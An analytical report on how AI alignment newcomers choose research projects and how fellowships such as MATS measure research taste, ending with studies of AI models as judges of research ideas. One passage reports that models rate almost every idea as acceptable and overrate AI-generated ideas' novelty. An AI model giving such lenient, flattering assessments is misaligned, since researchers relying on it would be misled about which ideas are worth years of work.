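Some mentors try to relieve the pressure to produce visible results. One conceded that projects with such results help fellows' careers most, even when a mentor would prefer them to think carefully. For a recent cohort, this mentor chose people who seemed happy to spend the whole programme thinking. The mentor had done the same during an internship in 2017 and produced little beyond some blog posts, but believed it had led to deeper thinking later. An applicant who wanted to work this way found few mentors offering it, and most seemed to want fellows to test very specific hypotheses.

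### Advice on choosing projects

Newcomers to AI alignment get early advice on choosing problems. By the eighth week of an introductory course, MAIA, an AI alignment group at MIT, expects participants to be able to discuss which problems are tractable, neglected or high-impact, and to know how to design fast experiments. The recommended reading includes work by Perez and Neel Nanda.

In *How I select alignment research projects*, Perez says a researcher can pick an important problem and look for an approach, or notice that something works and ask what it might be useful for. He uses both methods but thinks alignment researchers underrate starting from a promising result. He has seen many junior researchers spend a month reading, find a convincing criticism of every direction and lose motivation.

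Perez would rather researchers try an experiment that takes an hour or a day. They can then write two pages on the problem, the motivation and the planned experiments, and ask people they respect for comments. Often the most useful comment is that the project would not matter much even if it succeeded completely. He also asks what else he could be working on, because a slow project can always seem worth continuing until he compares it with a better one.

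Perez considers it a warning sign if an experiment takes more than a day or if the first one needs a month of preparation. He makes exceptions for very good ideas and for conceptual work, where experiments may not answer the question. He also warns that starting from results will probably work less well for junior researchers unless a mentor can confirm that the general direction is worthwhile.

One critic said this method amounted to doing what seems quick and easy while listening to what other people talk about. The critic argued that it would reliably produce papers, but that someone else would probably have done similar work anyway. Perez replied that his advice suits people who think some existing agendas are promising and short of researchers, and that anyone who thinks those agendas are poor or already have too many people should ignore it. So they disagree about what one more researcher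 would add, which newcomers are badly placed to judge.

Nanda's *My Research Process* treats taste as something people learn slowly, because a researcher may find out within hours whether an experiment worked, but it can take months to find out whether the project was a good idea. Nanda therefore advises beginners to rely on mentors or established directions at first, and to favour projects that give partial results quickly. They can learn more from a mentor by predicting the mentor's answer to each question and then studying where they were wrong. Olah recommends listing research ideas and asking a mentor to rate each from 1 to 10.

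These exercises give quick feedback, but only on how well the beginner agrees with the mentor. Someone who learned to predict one mentor perfectly would also predict that mentor's mistakes. Another of Olah's exercises is less prone to this problem. Researchers have many more ideas than they can try, so they can wait for other people to try some of them and compare the results with what they expected. This gives no feedback on ideas that nobody else finds attractive enough to try.

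One AI governance researcher advises beginners to act like start-up founders whose customers are the wider research community. The researcher expects 80% to 100% of beginners' ideas to be bad, and so suggests that they write down at least ten, ask someone senior to rank the best and notice which ones excite people. The researcher's most successful paper began when they made a casual remark at a meeting and a colleague unexpectedly called it interesting and original.

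One critic objected that some young researchers have great ideas and should work on them instead of adopting their seniors' taste. A defender of the advice guessed that more than 95% of new doctoral students in AI at Berkeley had bad ideas, often because they lacked knowledge or practical experience. The defender thought researchers should form strong views of their own, but not while they are junior. The critic doubted that people's original interests would survive the wait, since about three years is enough to change what someone finds interesting. The critic argued that senior physicists had for decades discouraged students from asking what quantum mechanics means and directed them towards difficult calculations. Many students came to share that preference, which may have delayed the foundations of quantum computing. The defender agreed that it would be bad to swap one's own question for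 a more established one, and that beginners shouldn't defer where no relevant experts exist.

Alon also gives advice that is nearly the opposite of the start-up model. He tells scientists to distinguish their own interests from the louder interests of other people, and to ask which problem they would choose if they were the only person on earth. Ideas that have kept coming back for months or years are more likely to make good projects than recent ones. The two approaches conflict partly because Alon wants a problem that will keep someone motivated for years, while the start-up advice is meant to help an unknown researcher get noticed.

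Alon's and Perez's advice is easier to reconcile. Perez wants experiments to start almost at once, but a student could run quick ones during Alon's three-month wait. Alon also expects projects to go off course, and thinks a researcher who gets lost may find a better problem than the original.

If most beginners follow Nanda's and Perez's advice, they will cluster on problems that give fast feedback. In a count of projects, this would look like streetlighting even if the projects were good training. AI agents could help beginners test more ideas in the same time, but if employers are right about automation, there will be fewer junior jobs to learn in.

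### Testing judgement at MATS

MATS has tried to measure research taste directly. Its *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 applicants for summer 2026 who evaluated a hypothetical research direction. The table shows how many of them were ranked by at least one mentor.

| Result | Applicants | Ranked by a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeded expectations | 55 | 47% |
| Met expectations | 173 | 28% |
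| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI | 24 | 12% |

If we picked one ranked and one unranked applicant at random, the ranked one would have the higher test score about 63% of the time. MATS's main score, which combines research, technical and soft skills, did about as well. The two scores were almost unrelated, so selectors could probably learn more by using both.

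This doesn't show that the test measures good judgement. Mentors apparently saw the results, so the results may have influenced their rankings, and MATS had no ratings of the fellows' later work when it did the analysis. The applicants flagged for misusing AI scored as well on average as the top group, so an unsupervised test of taste may increasingly measure the applicant's AI model.

Mentors also rate fellows during the programme. Employers suggested that every fellow leave with a standard evaluation of research taste, execution speed, communication and independence, which could help a fellow whose mentor the employer doesn't know. But such ratings may not distinguish these qualities well. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* analysed mentors' scores for domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and alignment with the programme's mission. A single overall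 factor accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation, depending on the cohort.

MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every score. Good fellows may also really be good at several things. Either way, an employer might learn little from a separate score for research taste beyond the mentor's overall impression. A mentor could give better evidence by describing two or three decisions the fellow made without help and how they turned out. Employers would also need to know how generously the mentor usually scores, since one MATS mentor gave sevens and eights out of ten to people they were excited about.

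Research plans may also show judgement, because fellows must explain what they want to study and why. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compared reviewers' scores for these plans with mentors' ratings in three cohorts. The correlation fell from 0.23 to 0.11 and then 0.06. The scores' correlations with later publication were practically zero, between −0.04 and 0.08. The reviewers may have recognised something that mentors' ratings and publication don't measure, such as a plan's value for reducing risk. But nobody has shown what a good score predicts, and this matters because fellows need a good review of their plan to get an extension.

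Critics of MATS and people who help run it disagree about whether it still selects for judgement. In a 2025 discussion, one critic said that half the fellows finished unable to explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Someone from MATS rejected this and said that measures of technical ability, including mentors' ratings and coding-test scores, had consistently risen. MATS's later analysis found that mentors' overall ratings had barely changed, averaging between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in each of four cohorts. Coding-test scores strongly predicted who got in, but not how mentors rated them afterwards.

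Stable ratings don't settle the dispute, because the mentors have changed too. The person from MATS agreed that a growing number of mentors care mainly about execution, so they could be giving the same scores for different qualities.

### Steering the choice of topic

Programmes also influence fellows' judgement by deciding which choices they get to make. MATS describes its process as a "chain of trust" in which it selects advisers, who select mentors, who select fellows, who often select projects. The earlier selections narrow fellows' options. This protects newcomers from many bad projects, but a mistaken belief shared by the advisers could affect a whole cohort.

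Funders can steer researchers more openly by inviting proposals on a published list of topics, as the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project does. Myers's study of medical research suggests that such calls mainly attract people whose work already fits, though newcomers should be easier to steer. To test whether it redirects researchers, the Alignment Project could compare the later topics of successful applicants with those of applicants who narrowly missed a grant, but its first grants are too recent for this.

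Theory conferences such as ILIAD bring together people with an uncommon interest who might otherwise work alone. In Kitcher's model, some approaches need a minimum number of researchers, and conferences could help them reach it. But a conference can't give its participants jobs, and in biology, junior researchers who worked on neglected subjects had worse career prospects. A theory fellowship does pay people for a while. Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS, runs one that people recommended to newcomers interested in studying how intelligence works.

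It is hard to say which programmes work best, because they attract different people. In the 2025 discussion, the person from MATS suggested tracking graduates of several programmes, including MATS, SPAR and PIBBSS, over time. Such a study would need to include rejected applicants with similar records, or it might mainly show which programme is hardest to get into.

### Longer fellowships and shorter trials

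Some of the employers that MATS interviewed said three-month projects were often too short to show whether a fellow could work independently or worked well only under close supervision. Fellows made a similar complaint in *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, where nearly all of those who stayed on said they had only begun to build momentum in the ten-week main phase and were far from publishable results. Some valued the extension mainly because it was less structured and left more time to explore.

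These fellows had won an extension and chosen to take it, so they were likely to approve of it. Myers and Tham's survey also suggests that more time alone may not make fellows bolder. A fellow who still needs a paper and a reference at the end of a year may choose a larger but still low-risk project.

Competition for the extension can also affect how fellows spend the first three months. MATS has offered workshops and reading groups on AI safety strategy, which might help fellows decide what matters, but few took part. One observer suspected that fellows couldn't spare the time while competing for further funding.

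Other employers wanted four-week trials, which could screen four or five times as many people but would produce less research. A short trial can show whether someone writes good code and works well with a team, but it can hardly show whether they choose good problems. Judging people sooner may also miss late developers like those in Ma and colleagues' study.

### Discussing proposals in pairs

Programmes could also give fellows more than one opinion before they commit to a project. Baig and colleagues used a procedure that a programme could copy. Four researchers each spent 90 minutes rating 15 proposals alone and 60 minutes discussing them in pairs. That is ten hours of work, or 40 minutes per proposal. At this rate, reviewing every project in a MATS cohort of 120 fellows would take 80 hours of researchers' time.

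After discussion, agreement fell from 56% to 46% for weakly confident judgements and from 49% to 42% for moderately confident ones. Only the most confident judgements escaped the fall, so it would be a mistake to treat the scores after discussion as final. Discussion could also turn a pair against an unusual idea, since low scores swayed reviewers most in Lane and colleagues' experiment. A programme can limit this by recording everyone's first scores and giving reviewers golden tickets.

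The discussion may help fellows more than the scores do. If two researchers disagree about whether a technique works on larger models, the fellow may be able to test it in a few days. If they disagree about how much tractability matters, the fellow learns that experts have not settled the question and has more reason to form their own view.

### AI models as judges of research ideas

Mentors have little time, so a model that could judge research ideas would be very useful to newcomers. Two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that the strongest models now agree with experts almost as well as experts agree with one another. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-generated ideas from 12 domains. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, and the scores from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correlated with the experts' at 0.59. If scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation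 of 0.57 means that two experts would agree on which of two ideas is better about 69% of the time.

*IdeaScientist* (2026) reports similar figures for 50 proposals. Two experts' scores had a correlation of 0.56, and the three best AI judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. The comparison slightly flatters the models, because an average is less noisy than one person's score. A third expert who agreed equally well with each of the first two would have a correlation with their average of

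0.56 / √((1 + 0.56) / 2) ≈ 0.63

The models were therefore probably a little below expert level, though with only 50 proposals the difference could be chance.

In a test by Baig and colleagues, models were much worse than researchers at judging AI safety proposals, but the test predates GPT-6 Astra. The best model scored 60% overall and 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions. Newcomers usually have to choose between projects that differ in this way.

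*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) is less encouraging. Models' ratings of research ideas agreed only weakly with experts' ratings. The models rated almost every idea as acceptable, while experts gave weak ideas harsh scores. Correlation doesn't detect this leniency, because adding two points to every score leaves it unchanged. Models also rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than human ones. A fellow might reasonably ask a strong model which of ten ideas to examine first, but a high score is a poor reason to spend a year on one of them.

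Models also seem worse at proposing research than at reading it. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI proposals with the ideas that researchers went on to pursue and found few matches. Human reviewers rated the unmatched proposals least likely to succeed, and neither newer models nor more background information closed the gap. *IdeaTaste* concludes that the models lack taste rather than just having different preferences. But reviewers in an earlier medical grant competition gave lower scores to novel proposals, so some of the unmatched ideas may have seemed weak because they were unfamiliar. Researchers could check by having AI agents carry out a random sample of the cheaper unmatched proposals.
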